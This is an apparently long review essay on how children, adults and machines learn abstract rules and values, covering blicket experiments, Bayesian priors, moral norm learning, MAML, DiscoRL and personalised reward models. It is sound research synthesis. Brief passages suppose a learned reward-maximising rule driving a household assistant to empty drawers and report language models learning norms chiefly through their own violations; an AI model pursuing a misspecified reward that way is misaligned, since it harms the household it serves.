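Adults do not always learn abstract rules faster than children, even though they know more and can hold more in mind. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues report an exception in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*. Their task used a machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. The experimenter calls these blocks "blickets", and nobody can identify one by looking. Some machines need only one blicket, while others need two.

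Participants first saw three blocks that made one of these rules clear. For the two-blicket rule, no block turned the machine on alone, but one pair did. Then everyone saw the same ambiguous events with three new blocks, D, E and F. D did nothing alone in three tries, E did nothing alone, and D and F together turned the machine on. If one blicket is enough, F must be a blicket and D must not be. If the machine needs two blickets, D and F are both blickets, and E might be too.

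The first experiment compared 32 four-year-olds with 138 undergraduates. After seeing the two-blicket machine, children called D a blicket 66% of the time, while adults did so 24% of the time. After seeing the one-blicket machine, both groups usually said that D was not a blicket.

A second experiment, with 74 children and 82 adults, tested whether children had merely been quicker to call things blickets or had picked the blocks they had seen on a working machine. The events were changed so that D and E had each been on the machine for as many successes as failures, and participants also chose which blocks they would use to turn the machine on. After two-blicket training, 92% of children and 25% of adults called D a blicket. To start the machine, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one. After one-blicket training, no child chose more than one. A third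 experiment replaced the machine with flowers that make a toy bear sneeze, in case adults had special expectations about devices. None of the 27 adults tested thought the flower in D's position was a cause.

Bayes' rule explains how a learner with more experience can do worse. Suppose the training events are 20 times as likely if the machine needs two blickets. They remain possible if one is enough, because the machine might be unreliable. A child who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the one-blicket rule ends up 87% sure that the machine needs two. An adult who starts at 99 to 1 sees the same events and ends up only 17% sure. These figures are invented, but Lucas and colleagues' model has the same form. It uses the formula

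probability that the machine turns on = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

where n is the number of blickets on the machine, b sets how many it needs and g sets how reliable it is. With g at 10 and b at 0.5, one blicket turns the machine on 99% of the time. With b at 1.5, one blicket almost never does and two do 99% of the time. The adults' answers fitted a prior concentrated tightly around a b of 0.2. The children's fitted a prior with an average of 1.2 and a much wider spread.

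Children who had no training answered much like those who had seen the one-blicket machine, so they, like adults, seem to expect that one cause is enough, but they hold the belief more loosely. Adults also change their judgments in response to evidence. *Developmental differences in learning the forms of causal relationships* (Lucas, Gopnik and Griffiths, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which adults rated how likely D was to be a blicket, from 0 to 10. Their average rating was 0.2 after one-blicket training and 3.1 after two-blicket training, still below the midpoint of the scale.

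A similar reversal may happen even earlier. Felsche and colleagues describe experiments in which a machine responded to how two objects were related, such as whether they were the same. Toddlers of 18 to 30 months chose the right kind of pair, but children of 30 to 48 months did not, perhaps because they had come to expect individual objects to make machines work.

Whether this makes children better learners depends on what they meet next. If most machines need only one cause, an adult's strong prior usually gives the right answer sooner. But the prior is a disadvantage when a machine is an exception, as it was for the household assistant that met an unusual family.

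### Adults who choose their own evidence

In all of these experiments, someone other than the learner arranged the evidence. In *Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (journal version 2024), Jiang and Lucas let adults decide which blocks to put on the machine. The best test depends on the general rule. If one blicket is enough to turn on the machine, testing blocks one at a time shows which are blickets. If the machine needs two, single blocks never turn it on, so testing them one at a time doesn't help identify the blickets.

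Participants began with three blocks, which allow only eight combinations, and later faced six or nine blocks, which allow 64 or 512. One experiment limited them to 45 seconds and the other to 12 tests, so in the last task they could not test every combination and had to rely on what they had learned about such machines. Some machines needed one blicket, some two and some three, and some were unreliable with only the minimum number.

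Jiang and Lucas compared their full model with three simpler versions. In one, the learner assumes that a single blicket is always enough to activate a machine. In another, the learner starts afresh with each machine, and in the third, the learner chooses tests only to find out which blocks are blickets. In the full model, the learner carries beliefs about the rule from machine to machine and gives some value to tests that reveal the rule, even when other tests would identify more blickets straight away. The full model predicted most participants' choices better than any of the simpler versions did. Many adults therefore seem to spend effort on gaining general knowledge that will be useful only later. The tasks were simple enough for people to come close to ideal reasoning, and Jiang and Lucas do not claim that people do so in complicated ones.

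### Does a good fit reveal the mechanism?

In the four experiments in *Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010), adults quickly learned what new objects could cause once they had encountered others of the same kind. A hierarchical model fitted the results better than competing models. It predicts people's choices by picking out the most probable explanation of the data, but the paper explicitly leaves open how a mind might find that explanation.

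The fits also differ in how strongly they support the models. Felsche and colleagues fixed their predictions before comparing them with the children's choices, so the model could have failed, and it did fail for strip length in the second experiment. Lucas and colleagues chose the priors that best reproduced answers they had already collected. They also point out that children might have the same priors as adults but move more readily to unlikely-looking explanations as they search. Both accounts make almost the same predictions in their task, so the data cannot show which is right.

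Smith and colleagues explain their results through attention. A child who repeatedly hears a name while handling things of one shape comes to look at shape whenever someone names something. This account needs no probabilities over rules. It may not even need a built-in notion of shape, since the researchers cite simulations in which a network came to represent separate features by learning categories. Poli and colleagues mention that preschoolers and a neural network both learned from a few examples how spoken names of multi-digit numbers map onto written ones, and extended the pattern to new numbers. Such networks learn by adjusting many connections and contain no explicit list of hypotheses.

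The children who heard no names are a problem for the simplest Bayesian account. The marble model learns from which features stay constant within a group. These children handled four pairs that each shared only a shape, and their choices with the trained kinds show that they noticed this. Under the model, they should also have expected shape to matter for new kinds, but they chose at chance. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the rule concerns names, about which these children had no evidence. But then the model's designer must add the assumption that named groups are special from the start.

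Names are not always necessary, because Dewar and Xu's infants learned a rule about boxes without them. Perhaps learners need something to show which objects belong together, and a box does this more clearly than an adult saying "here is one, here is another". However, Dewar and Xu infer the infants' expectation from a difference of about three seconds in looking time. Infants may look longer at something for reasons other than surprise, and those who saw only the last box may have done so.

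### What "fast" means here

Infants and children can learn abstract rules from very few distinct objects. Dewar and Xu's infants saw 12 objects from three boxes before each test, and Felsche and colleagues' children saw 12 strips of stickers. The children's choices did not improve reliably over six rounds, which suggests that most of their learning happened in the first round. The toddlers' rule took longer to learn, although it also involved few objects. They met only eight, but they played with them for 140 minutes over seven weeks and heard the experimenter name them at least 560 times.

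The tasks also involved few competing rules. The rule for boxes depended on either shape or colour, the rule for stickers depended on either type or length, and most of the machines needed either one blicket or two. Choosing between two equally likely rules takes one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss. Choosing among the 691 theories in Goodman and colleagues' simulation takes more than nine bits. Nobody knows how many rules the children considered, but a few clean examples would not have been enough if they had thought hundreds were plausible.

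The learners started with much of the knowledge they needed. Infants can tell "same" from "different" by seven months, according to earlier work that Dewar and Xu cite. Lucas and colleagues hinted to participants that two blickets might add up by telling them that blickets have "blicketness" inside them. Kemp and colleagues list what they built into their model before giving it any data, including the types of objects and events that matter and the existence of categories above individual objects. Experimenters usually gave their participants the same information by setting out boxes, machines and named toys, and they chose examples that fitted the rule.

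Within these limits, the experiments cover rules about the shapes, colours and types of objects, the places where things appear and the number of causes an effect needs. In each case the learner could see which observations belonged together. An assistant watching a family isn't shown these groupings. When a father leaves a toy on the floor on Friday, the assistant has to decide whether to count that as evidence about the father, the household or Fridays before it can learn a rule about any of them.

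## Do people acquire moral values this way?

When a parent objects to a toy on the floor, a child has to work out what the rule covers. It might forbid only dropping toys, or also walking past a toy that someone else dropped. It might apply to the children or to every visitor. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) that young children rarely hear explicit instruction about moral rules, and that what they do hear is mostly bare commands such as "don't!". Three-year-olds nevertheless have a subtle grasp of rules, often acquired without anyone listing the cases a rule leaves out.

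### Why examples favour narrow rules

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could do this with the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain word learning. If every example fits a narrow rule, the examples support that rule over a broader one, because the broader rule should also have produced some examples of other kinds. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but a six-sided die is (10 ÷ 6)¹², or about 459, times as likely to produce them as a ten-sided one.

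The same reasoning applies to the toys on the floor. Suppose people in this home walk past a dropped toy three times for every time someone drops one. Under the broad rule, all four acts are violations, so if the parents object to violations at random, one objection in four will be to dropping a toy. Under the narrow rule, every objection will be to dropping, because nothing else is a violation. A single objection to dropping therefore favours the narrow rule by 4 to 1, and four in a row favour it by 256 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4).

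This calculation depends on how the parents choose what to object to. If they never notice anyone walking past, the same four objections are equally likely under either rule, so the child learns nothing from them about which rule applies.

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on the work of Nichols and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants learned a rule from examples of people breaking it. When the examples showed someone's action causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example was enough to produce this pattern.

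The size principle alone makes one example weak evidence, so participants probably expected rules to concern acts before they saw the example. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people form this expectation as an overhypothesis, because most of the rules they learn forbid doing something and few forbid letting it happen. The expectation might instead be innate.

The studies tested whether learning other rules could shift the expectation. In the first, some participants learned three rules that forbade only producing an outcome, while others learned three that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In the last, participants read laws that either punished only deliberate acts or also punished accidents. Those who read the laws that punished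 accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

A few examples can therefore change an expectation that people already have. The studies do not show how people first acquired it, because evidence could also change an inborn expectation. May adds that broad rules are common in ordinary life. People often wrong each other by failing to pay debts, wash dishes or remember birthdays, and a theory of moral learning has to explain how children learn about those wrongs as well.

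### Whom a rule covers

Partington and colleagues applied the size principle to the question of whom a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island with about 100 inhabitants. For most participants, the island had two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and each was described as breaking a rule by wearing a ribbon. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

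If the rule covers everyone, violations should occur in both groups. It would then be a suspicious coincidence if all four violations came from a group that makes up a fifth of the population, so this evidence favours a rule for that group alone by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. If the group makes up four fifths of the population, the same evidence favours the narrower rule by only about 2.4 to 1.

| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Probability that the rule covers everyone, from even odds | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Starting odds for a rule covering everyone that would give the adults' answers |
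|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 28% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2 to 1 |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but the adults applied the rule to the other group far more often than the formula allows. Partington and colleagues explain this by a prior in favour of inclusive rules, which might itself be an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. However, no single prior accounts for all three results, as the last column shows. A learner that starts with no preference and counts the four examples together as about six tenths of one independent example fits the figures almost exactly. Participants might have discounted the examples if they suspected that the experimenters had picked them on purpose.

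The researchers gave a similar task to 120 children, using only the 20% and 80% groups. When the violations came from the small group, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 38% of the time, not reliably more often than adults. Five- and six-year-olds did so 66% of the time and paid little attention to the size of the group. This is evidence against the view that children automatically treat any group's habits as rules for that group only. If that view were right, naming two groups should have been enough for the youngest children to apply the rule to only one of them.

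People also draw conclusions about cases that no rule mentions. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues told adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book with two rules for mice. When each rule forbade a barn, adults rated the permissibility of visiting a third barn, which neither rule mentioned, at 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. When each rule allowed a barn, they rated it at 1.9. Adults thus used the form of two rules to infer whether an unmentioned action was allowed. An assistant told only "don't touch the train track" could similarly conclude that it may move everything else, including the grandfather's chair.

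Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people also use consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it is true for everyone or only relative to some standard.

These experiments extend the earlier findings from objects and machines to rules. But the rule about ribbons is morally neutral, and a participant can work out exactly who it applies to without caring whether anyone obeys it.

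### How to weigh other people

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how people trade off their own welfare against that of relatives, friends and strangers. The model has three parts: a way to represent such values, a way to infer them in other people, and a way to adopt them.

In the simplest case, a person values only their own welfare. The model then adds other people's welfare to what the person wants:

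utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ (care for each other person × that person's welfare)

Here γ runs from zero, for someone entirely selfish, to one. A learner could not memorise how much everyone cares about everyone else, since even a society of 20 people contains 380 such pairs. The model therefore derives care from general principles:

care for a person = special feeling for that person + the weights on all principles that apply to them

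The principles are relationships that can create obligations. Besides the self, they are kinship, shared group membership, being a person at all, direct reciprocity (as between friends) and indirect reciprocity (belonging to a wider circle of people who cooperate). Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a set of weights on these principles a moral theory.

Suppose a woman gives herself a weight of 0.5, kin 0.25, her own group 0.15 and all people 0.1, so that γ is 0.5. Her sister falls under all three of the other principles, so her weights add up to 0.5. A neighbour from her group gets 0.25 and a stranger from another group gets 0.1. The woman can give up 10 units of welfare to provide someone else with 30. That is worth doing for her sister, because 0.5 × 30 is more than 10, but not for the neighbour. If the benefit rises to 50, the neighbour is worth helping too. The stranger would have to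 gain more than 100. In the model, people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher utility.

A learner who watches such choices can infer the weights behind them. If the woman makes large sacrifices for her sister but rarely helps neighbours, she probably gives kin a high weight, and the learner can predict how she will treat a cousin it has never met. The hierarchical part of the model assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average, which the learner must also infer. What it learns about one member therefore helps it understand the others, just as marbles from one bag helped with the next.

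Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, all different and most of them made by its relatives and members of its own group. It quickly learned the values of those people but remained uncertain about the other group. It identified who belonged to the cooperating circle sooner than individual friendships, which were rarer.

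### Adopting a value

At this point the learner has accurate beliefs about other people's weights and no reason to change its own. A swindler can similarly know exactly how much his victims care about their families and use that to choose his lies.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fill this gap with two meta-values, which are preferences about what values to have. Under external alignment, learners want their weights to be close to those of the people they care about. They choose weights that minimise

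Σ care for each person × (own weights − that person's weights)²

The process starts with a child's attachment to a caregiver. The child moves its weights toward the caregiver's, and if the caregiver values the whole group, the child comes to care about other members and moves toward their weights too. In the simulation, learners with a strong attachment adopted the caregiver's values almost unchanged, while those with a weak attachment ended up near their group's average.

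The formula makes each new weight an average. If a child cares three times as much about her mother as about a neighbour, and her mother gives the group a weight of 0.4 while the neighbour gives it 0.2, she will settle on 0.35. Because an average cannot fall outside the range of its inputs, children who learned only this way could never come to value people whom nobody around them valued.

Internal alignment makes that possible. Learners want their principles to agree with their feelings about particular people, so they minimise

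Σ (care for each person − care that the principles alone give that person)²

One of the paper's examples is a father who treats gay people as outsiders and then learns that his own child is gay. He values the child much more than his principles imply. He can close the gap by giving more weight to all people and less to his group, which also changes how he values gay people he has never met. But he could also make an exception for his child, or come to love the child less. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention these alternatives but simulate only the change in weights.

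*Moral alchemy* (Magid and Schulz, 2017) provides some experimental evidence that caring about a person can change what one values. Participants rated a behaviour as more morally important when they believed a loved one cared about it more than they did than when they considered it outside a caring relationship. They were also more likely to expect third parties to see it as wrong. This fits external alignment, though it concerns judgements about a behaviour rather than a lasting change in how people act.

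### Fast and slow moral change

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then ran their simulated society over many generations. Each generation inferred the previous generation's values and used the two meta-values to form its own. At the start, people gave most weight to kin and their own group. In every generation, a fixed share of the 20 people formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver.

When those attachments formed at random, about half were between members of different groups. With one new attachment in each generation, values hardly changed. With three, the society shifted completely to impartial values after many generations, and with five it did so in three generations. When people instead formed attachments mostly with those they met often, who tended to belong to their own group, even five new attachments per generation took about ten generations to shift the balance toward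 impartial values. Without internal alignment, values changed little or not at all, however many attachments formed.

An admired figure with impartial values could shift the society within one generation through external alignment alone. The shift then stopped growing unless the figure kept influencing later generations, as saints do through stories.

These results are about simulated people, and the researchers decided who would become attached to whom. They also chose two groups of equal size with similar values. In one set of runs, a society that began with impartial values kept them even though most new attachments were within groups, which led Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues to suggest a "moral ratchet". But those runs included only positive feelings. When the researchers made a single learner hate one person, its values narrowed, so a society in which people also acquired enemies might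 not stay impartial.

The contrast between random and habitual contact may still help to explain why Americans' attitudes to gay people shifted within a few decades. May points out that polls show the shift across ages, ethnic groups and religious denominations. Few people seem to have learned a broader rule from an authority. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved relatives, friends and colleagues who later came out. Gay children are born into families of every kind, much as in the simulation with random attachments, whereas people of different races and religions often live apart. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest another reason why attitudes to race and religion change more slowly: people may have to experience an inconsistency repeatedly before they revise their principles.

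May uses this history to criticize Nichols's account. A learner can use the size principle to infer a community's rule from the cases the community condemns, but the principle does not explain why anyone would start to think the community had drawn its line in the wrong place.

### What the model takes as given

The learner in this model can adjust the weights on its principles but cannot add new ones. If people have obligations to future generations or animals that no combination of the six relationships can express, the learner will never represent them. The model also does not represent proportion, so it cannot capture the idea that someone deserves a reward for effort. It measures everyone's welfare on a single scale.

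People start with some concern for others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the capacity and inclination to give other people's welfare some positive weight as part of a universal human core rather than something a child infers. Attachment to a caregiver and the meta-values are also given. Without the meta-values, the learner would be in the swindler's position however much it observed.

The researchers suggest that people might learn the principles themselves from some more abstract starting point, but their simulations do not model this. They recommend the general design for machines, which would start with broad principles and learn the weights. They warn that a machine with too little built in would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much might be unable to express the values people hold.

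Work on shared norms separates knowledge from motive in the same way. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that gather apples near a river. Each agent assumes that most others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms. If it sees them pass up apples they would presumably like, it raises the probability that a norm forbids taking those apples. The agents learned with orders of magnitude less experience than agents that adapt their habits to punishment, and newcomers kept the norms going after experienced agents died.

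What an agent does with this knowledge depends on a separate term. For a single norm, its reward for breaking it is

reward from the action − probability that the norm holds × cost of breaking it

Learning changes how likely the agent thinks it is that a norm exists, but the researchers set the penalty for breaking it. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and the agent is 90% sure that a norm protects it. If the penalty is 2, the expected penalty is 1.8, which is more than the apple is worth, so the agent leaves it alone. If the penalty is zero, the agent takes the apple even if it is certain of the norm, unless it has some strategic reason to hold back.

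Language models also differ from people in how they gather evidence about norms. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether models can infer a hidden norm by interacting with others, reports that the models learned mainly from their own violations. They made most of their progress early and then improved little, although they kept receiving penalties. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both observation and their own violations. A learner that depends on its own violations has to break a norm before it can discover it.

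### Grammar, rewards and culture

Not everyone accepts that moral learning is statistical inference. John Mikhail and others hold that people are born with a moral grammar, comparable to the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Their main argument is that children make finer distinctions than anyone teaches them, such as the one between intended and merely foreseen harm. The size principle weakens this argument, because it shows how a few examples could support such a distinction. But a learner can prefer the narrower rule only if it can already represent both rules, and neither the ribbon study nor the work on acts and outcomes shows where that ability comes from. An innate grammar could supply the possible rules, and statistical learning could choose among them.

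Another tradition holds that people learn moral values mainly through reward, punishment and feeling. According to May, Nichols replies that only a sadistic parent would train a child by reinforcement when they could state the rule. May thinks people probably learn from both stated rules and reinforcement. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, and children may learn from experience that white lies go unpunished and cause little hurt.

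Adults learn from the results of their moral choices. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 people 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs against benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each choice before the next dilemma. Over the series, they shifted toward whichever way of deciding had produced better results, and many learned about the strategies in general. This is higher-level learning from outcomes, not from inferences about what other people value. Participants must still regard some consequences as better than others before they begin.

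Emotion could supply the motive that inference leaves out. Rottman and Kelemen (2012) describe Nichols's earlier "norms with feelings" proposal, which holds that children robustly come to see something as morally wrong only when a rule against it is combined with a feeling such as disgust. May reports that Nichols, in his later book, no longer thinks natural emotions can explain moral motivation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a different feeling, a "sense of should", which people may experience as anxiety about violating others' expectations. This anxiety is learned, and it gives people a reason to follow even an arbitrary rule about dress.

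Researchers also disagree about whether people evolved psychological mechanisms specifically for norms. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes the standard view, which Sripada and Stich proposed in 2006. On this view, people are born with one mechanism that detects local norms and another that stores them and motivates people to follow them for their own sake. Its defenders cite experiments in which people give money to anonymous strangers they will never deal with again, and pay to punish those who do not contribute. Six-year-olds will also give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people.

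Heyes argues that much of this machinery is cultural. In her account, people inherit general learning processes that they share with many other animals. The ability to think explicitly about norms is a "cognitive gadget", which each child builds from reasoning and thinking about other minds by interacting with other people. Adults therefore pass on the mental processes for grasping rules as well as the rules.

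If Heyes is right, children may learn some of what Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build into their model. They would still need the general learning processes, and would need to grow up among adults who already follow, enforce and talk about norms.

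## What have machines learned at the higher levels?

Researchers have trained machines to acquire starting assumptions, whole learning rules and expectations about what people want. Psychologists struggle to separate what a child inherits from what the child learns, but this is easier with machines because designers specify one part of the learner and training supplies the rest. How much these results help a value learner depends on what the designers still had to decide in each case.

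### Two loops

Most of this work puts one loop of learning inside another. In the inner loop, the machine learns a single task, such as where one family likes its things kept. In the outer loop, it adjusts its starting point or its way of learning across many such tasks, so that it learns the next one better.

A common method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), learns only a starting point. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns by moving them in small steps that reduce its errors. MAML splits the data from each task into two batches:

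inner loop: φ = θ − α × (slope of the error on the task's first batch, measured at θ)
outer loop: new θ = θ − β × (slope of the total error on all the second batches, after the inner loop)

Here θ is the starting point that all tasks share, φ is the result for one task, and α and β set the step sizes.

Suppose the household assistant has a single parameter, the number of toys a family likes to leave out at night. It has learned from earlier families to start at five. A new family leaves out eleven toys on each of two evenings. If each step moves the estimate a third of the remaining distance to eleven, the assistant arrives at seven after one step. The hierarchical model gave the same answer for families that typically differ by one toy. The estimate would be 8.3 after two steps and 10.9 after ten, when the earlier families would have almost no influence on it. Taking fewer steps therefore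 works like having a stronger prior.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) show in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that this match is exact for linear regression with squared errors. A fixed number of steps from θ gives the most probable answer under a bell-shaped prior centred on θ, and the outer loop estimates that centre from the data. The match is looser for other networks, where stopping early still keeps φ close to θ but φ may not be the most probable answer overall. MAML also keeps only one best guess per task, whereas the marble model kept a probability for every possible mix.

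Other meta-learners learn a new task without updating their parameters. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a network with a memory that is trained to predict sequences from many sources, such as coins with different biases. To predict well across all the coins, it has to work out each coin's bias from the flips so far. With ideal training, its predictions match those of Bayes' rule, with the training mixture of coins as the prior. The inner loop runs as the network reads the sequence. Language models learn from their prompts in this way.

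In either version, the designers still have to sort the observations into tasks, such as one for each family.

### Distilling a prior into a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) aimed to build a learner that needed as few examples as a Bayesian model but could also handle ordinary English. They started with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A Bayesian model built the rules from a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", and its prior gave more probability to rules that used fewer operations. McCoy and Griffiths drew many languages from this prior and used MAML to train a network to learn each one from a small sample.

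They then tested the network on 56 languages they had held back. It needed about as few examples as an earlier Bayesian learner, while an identical network without the special training needed about ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

The benefit for English was smaller. When the network learned from 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, the special training reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 19.75 to 19.67. For a small network with one thirty-second of the text, the training reduced perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

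McCoy and Griffiths wrote the prior themselves, choosing the basic operations and the preference for short rules. The outer loop only moved that preference into another kind of learner. To do the same for values, designers would first need a good Bayesian model of how human values vary.

There is also some doubt about whether the network acquired the prior. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that MAML gave the network a favourable starting point but no prior in the usual sense. When the network is trained on a new language, the only objective is still to reduce its errors on the examples. McCoy and Griffiths stopped this later training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues let it run to 55 passes or more, the network kept improving on the examples but became worse at predicting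 new strings. A Bayesian learner would not lose its prior through more passes over the same data.

Well and colleagues also replaced the original test, which covers only the 25 most common strings. In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As. With 100,000 examples, it reached only 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works at any length.

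*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) concludes that the outer loop gives the network reusable mechanisms, such as a way of counting, rather than a preference for simple rules. If it transferred such a preference, training on complicated languages should do harm. Training on just one language should be disastrous, because the learner would expect to meet that language every time. Neither prediction held. A single well-chosen language, with its symbols reshuffled between episodes, could help as much as 5,000 different ones. When the researchers switched to a type of network that cannot easily count, the benefit disappeared.

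This matters for anyone who hopes to instil an overhypothesis through the choice of training tasks. A network trained on 200 households may have learned that each household has one main concern, or just a shortcut for predicting where toys go. Either would work well on similar households.

### A learning rule found by machine

MAML improves the starting point but does not change the learning rule. Other researchers have tried to learn the rule too, mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to get more. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a system that discovered a complete rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The system learned the rule entirely in toy environments, yet the rule achieved reasonable results on Atari games.

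DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) took the idea much further. Its rule is a neural network that takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. The rule starts out random. Many agents learn with it at the same time, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the rule in the direction that would have improved their performance. One version was trained on 57 Atari games and a later one on 103 games of several kinds. DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing rules on a number of benchmarks, including games not used in its training, such as NetHack and Sokoban, which have very different screens and controls. Agents using it also learned to make predictions that nobody had defined for them, some of which anticipated large rewards.

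So a machine can discover a learning rule that carries over to new problems. But the outer loop needed a measure of performance. Gaspard (2026) states in *GREMLIN* that the outer loop trains the rule to increase the agent's reward. People had designed all 103 games, including their rewards.

Gaspard's own experiment shows that the content of those rewards matters little. Gaspard replaced the human games with sixteen artificial ones, in which one random network decided which action was correct in each situation and another scored the result, so the rewards meant nothing to anyone. In a single discovery run, the rule improved on its untrained version in all 26 games that Gaspard tried, six of which people had designed. It still scored below DQN, a standard algorithm written by hand, on most of them. Such a rule is a general method for increasing a numerical reward, and it would work equally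 well for an assistant rewarded for tidying a room and one rewarded for emptying the drawers onto the floor.

Discovery on this scale also takes an enormous amount of feedback. Gaspard estimates that the version of DiscoRL trained on 57 games needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best rule. A game can supply that much feedback, but a family cannot answer billions of questions. Families also adapt to the assistant, as when parents stop putting toys away because they notice that it does so for them. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), which tests learned rules with partners that adapt, points out that each of DiscoRL's training environments contained only one agent.

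### Learning how people differ

To learn a prior over what people want, a machine needs an outer loop in which the tasks are people or their goals. Early versions built on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations of related tasks to find a starting point from which a few demonstrations of a new task were enough to infer its reward function. In the same year, Yu and colleagues inferred the reward for a new but similar task from a single demonstration. The tasks were mostly simulated, and the researchers chose which ones to group together.

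Recent work usually replaces demonstrations with comparisons. A person reads two answers from a language model and picks one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores. The usual link between scores and choices is

probability of choosing answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)))

This is a feedback model, and the designers fix it. A single reward model trained on everybody's choices has to average over people who disagree.

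Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user as a task for MAML. Every user shares the same two base scores but combines them differently:

score for a user = w₁ × base score 1 + w₂ × base score 2

The inner loop adjusts a user's two weights with one step on that user's comparisons. The outer loop improves the starting weights and the base scores, with extra emphasis on users whom the model predicts badly.

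Suppose the first base score happens to track detail and the second brevity, and that both weights start at 0.5. A long answer has base scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and a short one has 0.4 and 0.7. The model gives the long answer a 49% chance of being the user's choice. If the user chooses it, a step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.70 and 0.24, which raises the chance for a similar long answer only slightly, to 54%.

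Cai and colleagues tested the method on conversations from 1,287 people, about six each, and on judgements of summaries by 40 people. They kept half of the people out of the outer loop. The table gives the accuracy for these new users. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model, with no training on this population | 59.5% | 62.6% |
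| One shared model, trained on other users from the population | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Meta-learned model, adapted to each new user | 64.9% | 69.5% |

A version built on a newer general reward model reached 65.2% and 69.8%. Learning from other members of the same population raised accuracy by about five points, and adapting to the individual added about one more. That small gain depended on the learned starting point. When the researchers removed the meta-learning and trained each user's weights independently, accuracy on the conversations fell to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalising.

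The model was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of new users with the lowest scores. Some of this is due to chance, since the lowest results from many short tests will always look poor. The extra attention to difficult users raised accuracy for this group by less than a percentage point.

More than two base scores brought no clear improvement. With two, only the balance between the weights can change which answer the model predicts a user will choose, so the model has in effect learned one dimension along which people differ. Six conversations with a chatbot may not reveal much more than that. This dimension captures very little of how people's values vary, and it leaves out the principles about kin, groups and strangers that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built into their learner.

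The new users also came from the same pool as the training users, and the best version was almost equally accurate for both (65.2% and 65.3%). This doesn't show how well a learned prior would work for a different population. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *FSPO*. They trained a language model on more than a million comparisons by users that other language models simulated. The model reads a user's earlier comparisons in its prompt and can write a short description of the user before it answers. Eight comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user, so the model depends heavily on its prior for everything else about the user.

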